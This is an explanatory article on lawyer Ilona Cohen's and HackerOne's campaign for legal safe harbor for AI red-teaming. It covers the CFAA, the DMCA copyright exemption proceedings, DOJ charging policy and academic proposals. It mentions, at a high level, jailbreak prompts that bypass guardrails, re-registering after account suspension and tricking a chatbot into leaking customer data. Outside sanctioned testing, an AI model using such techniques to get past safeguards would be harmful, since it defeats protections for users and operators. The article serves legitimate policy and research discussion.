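# Ilona Cohen's advocacy of legal safe harbor for AI red-teaming

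## Ilona Cohen, HackerOne and the legal protection of security researchers before 2024

Ilona Cohen is a US lawyer and the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, a company that connects organizations with outside hackers who look for flaws in their systems. She argues that AI systems need testing by people who do not work for their developers, and that unclear law deters many such people. She told the news site CyberScoop that companies are deploying AI faster than lawmakers can write rules for it, and that everyone bears the risk when testers are reluctant (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

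Cohen's remedy is a safe harbor, a rule or promise that protects people from legal action if they meet stated conditions. Security researchers already had several such protections by 2023, and most of her AI proposals since then extend them.

### Cohen and her employer

Cohen began her career at the law firm WilmerHale and was later counsel to the Senate Armed Services Committee. She spent nearly four years in the Obama White House, according to Stanford Law School's speaker biography, *Ilona Cohen*. She was first a special assistant to the president and associate White House counsel, then general counsel of the Office of Management and Budget. In The Regulatory Review's interview *Improving Regulation of AI and Cybersecurity*, she said the theft of more than 20 million federal personnel records in those years showed why proven security practices need to be widely adopted.

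She then ran the legal and compliance teams at Aledade, a health care technology company, before HackerOne announced her appointment on July 13, 2022. In the announcement, HackerOne (2022) credited her with a part in the White House cybersecurity work that led to Hack the Pentagon, the first US government bug bounty, which HackerOne ran. HackerOne's official biography, *Ilona Cohen*, still listed her in the post on November 28, 2026.

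HackerOne makes its money from organizations that want outsiders to test them. Some of its customers run a vulnerability disclosure program, a published set of rules for receiving reports of flaws from strangers. Others run a bug bounty, which also pays for valid reports. According to *When a Hacker Comes Knocking* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2023), the slides of a talk by Cohen and the lawyer Harley Geiger, PayPal's bounty program had paid nearly $10 million for more than 1,600 reports since 2018. The slides also distinguish the two legally, since a bounty gives hackers authorization to test, while a disclosure policy often does not.

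The company also sells AI red-teaming, the practice of probing an AI system for security flaws or for harmful, biased or otherwise unwanted behavior. In an engagement of 15 or 30 days, vetted researchers and automated agents attack the client's system. According to HackerOne's product page, *H1 AI Red Teaming*, clients worry most about leaks of one customer's data to another, and the findings also include biased or unsafe content. The page lists Anthropic, Snap, Adobe and IBM as customers. In July 2026 HackerOne joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program of restricted access to its Claude Mythos 5 model, as Salivio (2026) reported in *HackerOne joins Anthropic cyber defence AI programme*.

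Cohen has a commercial interest in her argument. Her post *Unlocking Trust in AI* moves directly from the need to test AI for bias and discrimination to HackerOne's services for doing so, and HackerOne can sell more of them if more companies invite outside testing. But researchers on a paid engagement already have the client's permission, and the legal risk falls mainly on researchers nobody hired. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group with no bounty platform to sell, has also urged Congress to protect independent researchers, and has called corporate safety teams too small to evaluate the full range of risks from general-purpose AI.

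### What an uninvited tester risks

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a shop's chatbot will reveal other customers' orders. The shop hasn't asked her to test it. She opens an account, accepts the terms of service and writes prompts meant to trick the chatbot into revealing those orders.

Her most serious worry is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main US federal law against unauthorized access to computers. A person can violate it by entering a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have. The penalties are both criminal and civil, according to the law firm Kaufman & Canoles' note *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*, so she could face prosecution, a lawsuit from the shop, or both. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. According to The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases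 updated charging policy* (2022), the Court held that people who have permission to access certain data do not violate the act by looking at it for a forbidden purpose. The ruling is of limited help to her because she never had permission to access anyone else's orders.

Copyright law is a less obvious danger. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 1201 bans bypassing a technological protection measure, meaning a technical lock, such as a password or encryption, that controls access to a copyrighted work. Copyright covers software, so a researcher who breaks a lock to inspect a program can violate Section 1201 without pirating anything.

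If the terms of service she accepted when she signed up forbid this kind of probing, the shop can sue her for breach of contract or close her account. It can close the account without a court or a lawyer, and doing so may end the research. Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington think tank, say AI researchers face account bans and suspensions because of their methods.

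### The 2022 charging policy

On May 19, 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors for the first time not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Under section *9-48.000* of the department's manual for its lawyers, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended to do such research and did so.

The department took its definition from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Under it, a tester must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, and must work in a manner designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The tester must also use the findings mainly to improve the safety or security of that type of device, machine or online service, or of its users. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify, even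 if they call it research.

The department's policy also covers violations of terms of service, and this part protects other people as well as security researchers. Prosecutors may not charge a person with exceeding authorized access merely for violating the terms of a website open to the public. For example, the department will not charge someone for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites. Prosecutors can bring an "exceeds authorized access" case only if the defendant knowingly crossed a barrier that exists in code or configuration, such as the division between one user's account and another's.

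The tester who gets the chatbot to show her other people's orders has arguably crossed that kind of barrier, so she depends on the good-faith clause. The clause is weaker than a statute because the policy, as the department wrote, is guidance for government attorneys and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The policy also may not have changed much in practice, since Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said in the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* that the department had never been interested in prosecuting good-faith research.

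The larger gap is that the policy covers only federal prosecutors. The digital rights group EFF complained in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that it did nothing about civil suits or state anti-hacking laws, some of which are broader than the CFAA. Nearly a year later, companies were still commonly threatening to sue researchers, according to CyberScoop's *New hacker advocacy group seeks to protect work of security researchers* (2023). State officials had also made threats, as Missouri's governor did against a journalist for an article about a flaw in the source code of a state website.

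A company can also worsen a tester's position under the federal policy by sending her a cease-and-desist notice. If the notice is unambiguous, the department regards any further access as unauthorized once she has received and understood it.

### The copyright exemption

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Register's recommendation, can exempt particular kinds of work from Section 1201's ban. People who want a new exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of those works over the following three years.

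Security researchers won a DMCA exemption in 2015, which the security company Rapid7 welcomed in *New DMCA Exemption is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015). The exemption then required researchers to work on a lawfully acquired device and not violate any other applicable law, including the CFAA. The current wording, published in the Federal Register (2024), also lets them work on someone else's computer or network if its owner or operator authorizes it. Breaking another law no longer forfeits the exemption, though researchers can still face liability under that law.

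Under the exemption, a researcher can buy a car, take it home and break into its software. But a commercial chatbot usually runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers, so if testing it means bypassing a technical lock, the researcher needs the operator's authorization, which an uninvited tester does not have. The exemption also covers only work on security flaws, and its definition of good-faith research is almost identical to the Justice Department's.

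### HackerOne's Gold Standard Safe Harbor

Because much of the risk depends on permission, a company can remove a large part of it by giving permission in advance. The code-hosting company GitHub does this for its own bug bounty. It treats research that follows its policy as authorized under the CFAA, waives DMCA claims for bypassing technical protections on the applications in the program, and grants a limited exemption from its site policies. But when each company drafts its own promise, hackers have to read and interpret each one.

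On November 16, 2022, four months after Cohen arrived, HackerOne launched the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a standard text that any customer could adopt. KAYAK, GitLab and Yahoo were among the first adopters. A company that adopts the *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* declares good-faith security research, as the Justice Department defines it, to be authorized activity. The company waives any of its terms of service that conflict with such research and promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical locks on the applications covered. If somebody else sues, the company will take steps to make known that the research was done in good faith. It cannot bind that other party or authorize testing on infrastructure that belongs to someone else.

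In its guidance to customers, HackerOne explained how the promise should work:

- Protection applies by default to all good-faith research that the researcher ethically discloses. If it depended on accepting terms at the moment of filing a report, researchers could not be sure about the work they had done before filing.
- The company may not decide on its own that a researcher acted in bad faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they cannot, look to best practices in the field.
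- The company may not withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement. Clear evidence of bad faith is a different matter, since in that case the protection never applied.

The guidance includes rules against unilateral judgment and retroactive withdrawal, but the short statement that customers publish does not. HackerOne also names nobody to settle disputes. If a company denied that a researcher had acted in good faith, the researcher would have to argue from the definition in the statement, perhaps in front of a judge.

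At the launch, HackerOne (2022) pointed to its own survey, in which more than half of hackers had found a vulnerability and not reported it. Twelve percent cited threatening legal language, while 20 percent said the organization had been difficult to work with before. The survey supports the claim that legal threats keep some flaws hidden, but not that they are the main reason. It also excludes people who never started testing, the group Cohen worries about most with AI.

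Adoption was voluntary in 2022. HackerOne has since switched the statement on by default for new programs, and in January 2026 it added a separate safe harbor for AI research.

### The Hacking Policy Council

A company's promise covers only its own systems. On April 13, 2023, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law launched the Hacking Policy Council, an industry coalition to lobby for changes to the law. The founding members were the bug bounty companies HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti, the consultancy Luta Security, Google and Intel. Cohen represented HackerOne on the council's advisory committee, according to the founding announcement (Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, 2023), and Geiger coordinated the group. The security company Trend Micro announced that it had joined that September, in *Cybersecurity leader brings global threat intelligence to industry consortium* (2023).

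Cohen explained to CyberScoop that "there are advocacy groups for reptile owners but not hackers." But the founders were all companies, with concerns of their own. Google's head of security policy wrote in Snyder (2023), *New initiatives to reduce the risk of vulnerabilities and protect researchers*, that the company joined because governments had begun to pass or propose laws requiring companies to disclose vulnerabilities to them privately. One of the Council's first targets was the European Union's draft Cyber Resilience Act, which would have required companies to report vulnerabilities within 24 hours. Geiger feared that dozens of agencies would hold a rolling list of unfixed flaws.

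The goals the Council published in April 2023 covered bug bounties, good-faith security research, penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system) and independent repair, but not AI. The current list, on the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *What We Do* page, includes AI red-teaming.

### Where security research stops

The shop's chatbot shows why the coalition had to add it. If the tester gets the chatbot to reveal another customer's orders, she has found a security flaw in the ordinary sense, because information has reached someone who should not have it. The Justice Department's definition covers her work, and so does the Gold Standard Safe Harbor if the shop has adopted it.

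Suppose an employer uses a similar chatbot to screen job applicants, and a second tester shows that it rates identical applications differently according to the applicant's race. The discrimination may do more harm than a leaked order history, but it involves no breach, so it is hard to call it a "security flaw or vulnerability," and the definition covers only people who work *solely* on those. The definition also mentions "safety," but in the part about how a researcher uses the results, and the tester would still have to meet the part about what she was looking for. Geiger and Chopra put inaccuracy, toxicity and synthetic intimate imagery in the same position as discrimination, and add that companies generally write their disclosure policies to exclude such problems.

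The bias researcher has some protection. If she only submits invented applications in breach of the employer's terms, federal prosecutors should not charge her, because the Justice Department's rule on terms of service applies whatever her purpose. Her position gets worse if she has to get past a technical barrier, or if she continues after the employer sends a cease-and-desist letter. She probably could not then invoke the good-faith clause, though a security researcher could. The security exemption to Section 1201 would not cover her if she had to break a digital lock. Even if the employer had adopted the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, it could still sue her over the contract or close her account, since that safe harbor waives a company's terms only for security research.

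Cohen told Johnson that the charging policy gave security researchers a lot of clarity, but that "it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research."

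## The request for a copyright exemption for AI research, 2023–2026

The first attempt to protect that other research was a request for a copyright exemption, made in the three-yearly review that had already given security researchers theirs. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council took part in the ninth round, which ran from June 2023 to October 2024. The Copyright Office refused the exemption, but its reasons gave AI researchers part of what they wanted.

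### From generative AI to AI trustworthiness

Jonathan Weiss, not Cohen or the Council, made the first request, petitioning in 2023 for an exemption for research on generative AI. In October, the Copyright Office made it Class 4 of seven proposed new or expanded exemptions. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Starts Rulemaking on New AI, Repair Exemptions* (2023) described the proposal as access to generative AI models to examine possible bias. An opponent later read the petition as a request about security in generative AI. On either reading, it was narrower than the request that followed.

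On December 21, 2023, the Council submitted its own draft language. Geiger explained it at the April 2024 hearing, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's transcript, *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). The draft covered computer programs on a "lawfully acquired device or machine" on which an AI system operates. It used existing federal law's definition of an AI system, so it was not limited to generative models. It allowed researchers to break a digital lock solely for good-faith AI trustworthiness research, and barred them from using or keeping the results in a way that infringed copyright.

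The first draft used "alignment" where the later one used "trustworthiness." Geiger told the Office that "alignment," which he took to mean keeping AI consistent with societal norms, could also have worked. The Council switched because the National Institute of Standards and Technology and international standards bodies had already defined "trustworthiness" to include bias, resilience, validity and reliability. Geiger said these definitions also cover copyright infringement, since a model that reproduces protected works against its designers' intentions is unreliable. Including infringement might have appealed to copyright owners, but Michael Ayers, the lawyer for the licensing body behind Blu-ray encryption, called it "a tough call." He doubted that finding some infringement later would make up for the material that breaking digital locks might expose.

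OpenPolicy, a policy company whose chief executive, Amit Elazari, had researched algorithmic auditing, also asked the Office for an exemption that covered more than generative AI. Supporters argued that the distinction between generative and other AI was artificial. Facial recognition, for example, is not generative, but researchers have good reason to test it for bias.

The new draft took the phrase about a lawfully acquired device from the security exemption, and the phrase fit remotely hosted chatbots poorly in both. Steven Englund, who represented film, music, news and video game trade groups, said he had trouble relating the device language to different kinds of AI systems. His objection was valid, and it mattered to the uninvited testers whom the exemption was supposed to help.

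In its first comment, also dated December 21, HackerOne focused on researchers' fear of legal liability. It compared AI researchers to the plaintiffs in *Sandvig v. Barr*, who feared that using fictitious accounts to test websites for discrimination would violate the CFAA. HackerOne added that organizations anxious to avoid bad publicity had used anti-hacking laws against well-meaning researchers. The court in *Sandvig* decided in 2020 that the planned research would not violate the CFAA, which weakens the comparison. The plaintiffs got a clarification of the law rather than an exception to it, and the Section 1201 request would soon have a similar outcome.

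### Why bounties would not be enough

Some AI companies let selected researchers access their models, and some organizations run bias bounties, which pay for reports of biased output. In HackerOne's reply comment of March 18, 2024, Cohen wrote that such programs complement an exemption but cannot replace it, because they are limited in scope, are open to few people, and do not cover copies of a model that run on other companies' platforms.

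To illustrate the problem with copies, Geiger described a shopping site that licenses a generative model and builds it into its own service. The model's developer might run a bias bounty, but the shopping site might not, and the model may behave differently there than in the developer's own product. A researcher who is more interested in the site's version would then have no program to join.

Shayne Longpre, a PhD student at MIT who testified for a group of academic researchers, said that companies select participants from applicants, and that many leading researchers had applied and been turned down or heard nothing. Geiger added that the programs usually restrict which methods participants may use and what they may disclose. Such restrictions are reasonable for a company that pays for the testing, but they limit what an independent researcher can find out and publish.

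At the hearing, Melinda Kern, a lawyer at the U.S. Copyright Office, asked Cohen why existing programs were not a reasonable alternative, and mentioned a Defense Department bounty for AI bias that she believed had ended in February 2024. Cohen replied that existing protections were mainly for security testing, and that HackerOne needed wider ones to cover the programs it runs for the department and other government customers. This answer was weak, because a customer that hires HackerOne to look for bias has already agreed to the search.

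Cohen had made a better case earlier in the hearing. A software developer might hire HackerOne to test a product for bias, and the testers might trace the fault to the underlying large language model, which belongs to a bigger company. The customer can authorize tests of its own product, but not of the other company's model. Cohen said there had been "some concern" about whether to report such flaws. So even paid testers, who have the most legal protection, can find themselves without it.

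Cohen did not name a specific case. The hesitation she described was also about reporting flaws, whereas Section 1201 prohibits bypassing digital locks. Still, testers who report a flaw usually have to explain how they found it, and that explanation could become evidence against them.

Morgan Reed, president of the trade group ACT | The App Association, offered a different explanation for why bias bounties are scarce. He said that a security test clearly shows whether the hacker got into the machine, but whether an answer is biased can depend on the reader's culture, so a company that pays for each report has a harder time deciding which reports qualify. This explains why companies restrict the programs, but it does not help the researchers they exclude. Cohen, whose company sells bounty programs, returned to those researchers in her closing remarks, saying that the programs do not extend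 to all providers or to all good-faith researchers.

### The opponents' case

No AI developer testified against the exemption. Besides Reed and Englund, the opponents were Ayers and David Taylor, whose clients license the locks on Blu-ray discs and DVDs. Reed said he agreed that bias testing was important. Most of the dispute was about whether copyright law was the right place to protect it.

#### Whether a guardrail is a lock

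The Council had named three kinds of technological protection measure: account requirements, limits on how often a person can use a system, and guardrails, which keep a model from producing harmful or biased output. Cohen testified that HackerOne's researchers bypass guardrails to find the rare cases in which a system produces something inappropriate, so that its owner can fix the problem. The legal question was whether bypassing a guardrail counts as circumvention under Section 1201, which covers only measures that control *access* to a copyrighted work.

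Taylor did not think so. He compared a prompt that gets past a guardrail to a cheat in a video game, which makes the program behave differently without giving the player access to anything. He said the only way he knew of to circumvent a password was a brute-force attack, which nobody was proposing. Ayers was also skeptical, and Englund said the proponents had not given enough detail for him to answer.

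Geiger replied that the statute also covers avoiding or bypassing a measure, so a researcher can violate it without guessing a password. He gave the example of a researcher who opens a new account to continue after the company suspends the first one. He would call a jailbreak prompt, written to get past guardrails, a violation if the guardrail blocks access to protected information about the system and the prompt gives the researcher that information. If the Office disagreed, he said, it would be "an excellent thing" to clarify in writing.

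The proponents were in an awkward position because they had to argue that ordinary AI research might be illegal to justify an exemption, while their opponents argued that much of it was probably legal already. But because Geiger had requested written clarification, the Council could gain something even if the exemption was denied.

#### Whether the obstacle is the contract

Englund's best argument was that if fear of breaking a company's terms of service was stopping projects, an exemption would not revive them, because the Copyright Office cannot release anyone from a contract. The academic group had attached to its comments an open letter signed by more than 350 researchers and others. Englund said he had searched the letter for any reference to circumvention or Section 1201 and found none.

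Longpre's own examples tended to support Englund. His lab had considered studying the trustworthiness of an AI company's systems, read the terms and emailed the company, which never replied. The researchers worried about liability if they broke the terms by going ahead, or if they opened new accounts after a suspension. Some of his co-authors who tested the image generator Midjourney lost their accounts and the money they had paid for them, and an exemption from Section 1201 could not have restored either.

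Geiger answered that the terms were "beside the point" because the Council was asking for relief from only one statute, and companies could still set whatever terms and suspend whomever they liked. Longpre said the letter's signatories had written about fear of legal reprisal in general and had not tried to list statutes. Both replies are fair, and they show that researchers faced several legal risks at once, but the proponents had to prove that Section 1201 was the one stopping the research, and neither reply does so.

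Reed suggested that companies and researchers could solve much of this by talking to each other. He pointed out that Microsoft and Google already had people in Geiger's coalition, and said he was disappointed that nobody had answered Longpre's email. Geiger thought it unrealistic to make researchers negotiate with every operator, and said such negotiations would compromise their independence. Elazari added that companies had not widely adopted template contracts promising safe harbor even in security, where they had existed for years.

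#### Whether there was enough evidence

Taylor complained that the proponents had offered hypotheticals. He said security researchers had brought the Office concrete examples in successive proceedings before they got their exemption. Cohen replied that the Office already had that "terrific record" and that supporters did not need to duplicate it. This was her weakest argument at the hearing. As Taylor pointed out, each exemption needs its own evidence, and the new one was meant to cover research that the security exemption did not.

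Geiger relied on the more-likely-than-not standard and thought hundreds of worried researchers were enough to meet it. The proponents also had to show that the research was a lawful use of copyrighted software. Kern said the Office knew of no court decision on whether this kind of research was lawful use. Geiger called it fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and said the analysis was the same as for security testing. Englund disagreed, partly because the exemption would cover commercial testers and might expose films and games as well as code.

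The Office also asked whether it should wait for the next round, since it was still studying AI and copyright. Englund said it should. Longpre argued that three years was too long to wait, because AI systems had gained more than a hundred million users in two years.

#### How far the text would reach

Englund said that once the draft covered all AI systems, it applied to video games with AI features and streaming services with AI recommendations. Researchers who broke the digital locks on games might also need to break those on consoles, which the industry associates with piracy. Ayers asked whether someone would be allowed to break the encryption on a Blu-ray player that uses AI to sharpen the picture in order to find out whether it treated faces of different races differently.

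Geiger called this a "terrific example" of research that the exemption should cover. He noted that several existing exemptions apply to computer programs in general, so one limited to programs that run AI systems would be narrower. He also said there was no evidence that the exemption would increase piracy.

He was right about the existing exemptions, and it is legitimate to study bias in a disc player. But by welcoming the example, he confirmed the disc companies' fear that a request that began with generative AI could end up covering their players. Narrower wording might have avoided their opposition, but it would also have left out systems that Longpre and others wanted to test, such as facial recognition.

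### Support inside the government

The proponents' most important supporter was the Justice Department's computer crime and intellectual property section, which enforces the laws at issue. In a letter to the Copyright Office, the section wrote that the security exemption covered many kinds of AI research but might not cover research that "falls outside of security concerns." Geiger read out the section's conclusion that good-faith research on potentially harmful AI outputs should be exempt.

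Cohen cited the letter as proof that the proponents had brought their request to the right agency. Englund thought the section had been writing mainly about security and might not have realized how much the draft would cover. The letter's passage on harmful outputs makes it hard to accept that security was the main subject. Englund argued more convincingly that the Copyright Office had to apply copyright law for itself, whatever prosecutors preferred.

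Senator Mark Warner also wrote to the Office. In *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner’s Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*, Cohen quoted his argument that the public's safety and fair treatment depend on people studying AI for bias and other harmful results. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, also supported an exemption. It sent the Register its written views on all the proposals on September 24, 2024.

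### The refusal and the "partial win"

The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the proposed exemption, Class 4, on October 18, 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed her recommendation. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Perlmutter stressed that a refusal was not a judgment on the merits of the research. The statute required particular evidence, and proponents who did not provide it could try again in the next round or go to Congress.

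IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the central reason for the denial was that an exemption would not cure the harms the researchers alleged. This was close to Englund's argument about contracts, since a company can suspend researchers for breaking its terms with or without Section 1201.

The Register also answered the question Geiger had wanted answered in writing. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, she concluded that common research techniques, such as using jailbreak prompts to get past guardrails or opening a new account after a suspension, do not by themselves violate Section 1201. Taylor's view of guardrails had largely prevailed, but it helped the researchers he was opposing, because they do not need an exemption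 for techniques the law does not forbid.

The Council therefore called the result a partial win, and Cohen wrote in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the ruling had reduced the legal risk for independent researchers. Casey Ellis, the founder of HackerOne's competitor Bugcrowd, went further, telling Security Magazine that good-faith researchers could now use the listed techniques "without fear of reprisal under DMCA."

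Ellis overstated it somewhat. An exemption is a regulation that a researcher can invoke in court, while the Register's reading of the statute is an expert opinion that a judge can reject. A company could still sue, though it would have to explain why the Copyright Office was wrong. The opinion is better than an exemption in one respect, since it does not expire after three years.

The ruling removes most of the worry about copyright law for a tester who sends trick prompts to a hiring chatbot, unless she has to decrypt the software to find out why it discriminates. It does not change her risks under the CFAA or the employer's terms of service.

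### The tenth proceeding

The next round began on June 9, 2026. Petitions for new exemptions and renewals were due on August 24. On October 28, the Copyright Office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which had drawn serious opposition. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the good-faith security research exemption among those up for renewal. The computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin filed one of the renewal requests, *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*.

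Renewal keeps an exemption's wording unchanged, so extending this one to bias or other trustworthiness research would take a new petition. The U.S. Copyright Office has sorted the petitions for new or expanded exemptions, along with the contested one on medical devices, into ten classes. Its overview, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), names only the class on software repair, so it does not show whether AI research is among the other nine or whether HackerOne or the Council petitioned again. Supporters of the proposed classes have until December 7, 2026, to submit their evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. Exemptions from this round will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

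## Requests to prosecutors, agencies and AI developers, 2023–2026

While the copyright request was pending, Cohen also wrote to the Justice Department, which prosecutes CFAA violations. She addressed her April 16, 2024, letter to Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco, Nicole Argentieri of the Criminal Division, and John Lynch, the head of the computer crime section. Lynch had sent the Copyright Office his section's letter of support the day before.

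### The letter to the Justice Department

In HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024), Cohen asked the Justice Department to explore a charging policy for good-faith AI red-teaming and trustworthiness testing. She argued that the department's 2022 policy focused on security research, while AI systems also need testing for bias, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation. The new policy would protect good-faith testers, but not people who extorted companies or copied large volumes of data.

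Cohen's two smaller requests were for government, industry and civil society to agree on how independent testers should behave, and for the legal rules for sharing cybersecurity information to also cover findings about AI trustworthiness.

Under such a policy, federal prosecutors would decline to charge someone testing a hiring chatbot for racial bias, even if she got past a technical barrier, as they already would a security researcher. But the employer using the chatbot could still sue her, and a state prosecutor could charge her under state law. In August 2023, the Hacking Policy Council called for reform of state charging policies, according to *Advocacy and Activism*, a list of public statements kept by disclose.io, an advocacy project for security researchers.

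The risk of a federal charge was probably already small. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* that prosecutors must consult the computer crime section before bringing CFAA charges, and that section had just endorsed research into harmful AI outputs. A written policy would still have been useful, because researchers could have shown it to a lawyer instead of guessing what the section would advise in private.

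### The department's answer

Argentieri replied on October 2, 2024, in a speech at a symposium in Washington, published as *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*. She agreed with much of Cohen's case. She said that AI red-teaming can protect people from discrimination and other harmful outcomes as well as from security flaws, and that the department was ready to support it.

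Argentieri promised to revise the department's Vulnerability Disclosure Framework, its 2017 advice to organizations on setting up disclosure programs, but did not announce a new charging policy. The revision would cover reports of flaws in AI systems and address intellectual property law. While working on it, the department would ask researchers and companies whether they worried about criminal statutes. Argentieri also encouraged AI companies to start disclosure programs or extend the ones they had.

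The framework differed from the charging policy Cohen had requested, which would restrain prosecutors regardless of what the tested company wanted. The framework helps companies describe what they authorize. According to the Department of Justice's 2017 text, a clear description substantially reduces the likelihood of a civil or criminal CFAA violation. This is useful where a company has a program, and unlike a charging policy, it also helps against lawsuits. But it would not help someone testing a company that had never invited reports.

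Cohen nevertheless welcomed the speech. In the press release *HackerOne Applauds DOJ’s Actions to Protect Good Faith Research on AI*, HackerOne (2024) quoted her praising the department's "advocacy" of wider protection. The word was accurate because the department had supported a copyright exemption it could not grant and had not changed its own charging policy.

The Department of Justice does not appear to have published the revised framework. The administration changed in January 2025, and the department's *Cybersecurity Unit* page lists no publications on AI. In January 2026, Cohen told Johnson that the charging policy did not necessarily apply to all AI research. Since the department had offered no further guidance, she wanted industry to do the kind of groundwork that had helped hackers win the 2022 policy.

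On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice issued guidance on AI, but it was for companies that use AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the guidance explains how prosecutors will judge a company's controls and creates no new legal obligations.

### Comments to other agencies

HackerOne and the Council also filed comments with agencies that were writing rules or advice on AI. The Council first recommended legal protection for AI red-teaming on December 12, 2023. The Council's list of filings, kept by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, and the list on HackerOne's *Public Policy* page include no comment to NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that later supported the copyright exemption.

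#### The standards institute

In early 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was preparing guidelines for testing AI under President Biden's executive order. Cohen signed HackerOne's comment of February 2, *RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2024). She asked for a technical guide to the different kinds of AI test, since the order called them all "red teaming." She also gave advice based on HackerOne's own engagements. For example, testers need precise objectives, because a vague instruction to make a model produce a harmful image brings in reports that technically satisfy the instruction but miss its intention.

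Cohen also asked NIST to recommend bias bounties and a separate process for receiving reports of flaws unrelated to security, because the people who can assess a biased output are often not the ones who fix software. She wrote that existing liability protections should extend to this work. The Hacking Policy Council filed its own comment the same day, stressing that testing should be only one part of a security program.

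NIST could recommend such protections but could not grant them, and by Cohen's own account nobody else had done so by October 2025.

#### The budget office

HackerOne had more success at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), where Cohen had been general counsel. It filed comments in April 2024 as OMB prepared rules for federal agencies that buy AI. HackerOne policy counsel Woolslayer wrote in *New Guidance for Federal AI Procurement Embraces Red Teaming* that the company had recommended red-teaming, openness about testing methods, and a written list of the harms each agency wants to avoid.

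OMB adopted much of this in a memo later that year. It required agencies buying generative AI for general use across an organization to have vendors document their red-teaming results, and encouraged agencies to ask about nine categories of risk. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025.

The memo gave vendors a reason to pay for red-teaming, which HackerOne sells. But vendors authorize the testers they hire, so the memo did not help the people Cohen says are most at risk. HackerOne succeeded in Washington only on the part of its agenda that required no change in the law.

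#### The White House science office

In March 2025, HackerOne answered a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for ideas on a national AI plan. The company asked the government to encourage testing of high-risk AI systems before and after release and to protect good-faith researchers from legal risk.

Seven months later, the same office asked which regulations were holding AI back. Cohen signed HackerOne's reply, *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She wrote that "no action has yet been taken" to extend protection to broader AI trustworthiness research, and asked the office to lead agencies, including the Justice Department, in providing it.

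Cohen's argument changed more than her request between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 she put bias and discrimination first among the harms that testers look for. In 2025 she wrote of "unintended outcomes, toxic content, and other non-security harms," mentioned bias only when recalling the department's support for the copyright exemption, and presented legal clarity as a way to lower barriers to innovation. The new argument was sensible for an administration that, as Johnson reported, had shown little interest in AI safety, but it has not yet produced a safe harbor.

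In August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted companies conduct offensive operations against cybercriminals, according to disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The memorandum left the CFAA unchanged and created no safe harbor for researchers.

### What academic researchers asked of AI companies

Six weeks before Cohen's letter to the Justice Department, a group of academics made a similar case to AI developers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024). The paper found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws, and reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

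The group described how this affected research, based on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Some researchers studied milder problems to avoid trouble, for instance by testing a model's text rather than its more provocative images. Others did not know whether they could publish a method and shared it only with close contacts. These accounts come from people with direct experience, but they do not show how often this happens.

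Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments, the first being a legal safe harbor for good-faith research that follows a company's disclosure policy. They started from the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research and widened it to include attempts to elicit any behavior that a company's usage policy normally forbids. The wider definition would cover research on bias as well as security.

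The second was a "technical safe harbor", meaning protection from account suspension. A company could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers receive protected accounts, or it could offer a transparent appeal to researchers whose accounts it had suspended. Either would make it harder for the company to favor researchers who share its views.

In the open letter that the academics also sent to the Copyright Office, more than 350 people called on companies to adopt a safe harbor. They argued that existing policies "chill independent evaluation," as quoted in Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*.

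Cohen wanted the government to restrain its prosecutors, while the academics wanted companies to give up some of their power to sue or block researchers. The academics' proposal fits the recorded cases better, because companies imposed the account suspensions that Longpre's group reported, and a new charging policy would not have reversed them. But a company's promise does not bind the government, and the companies that most need outside scrutiny may be the least willing to make one.

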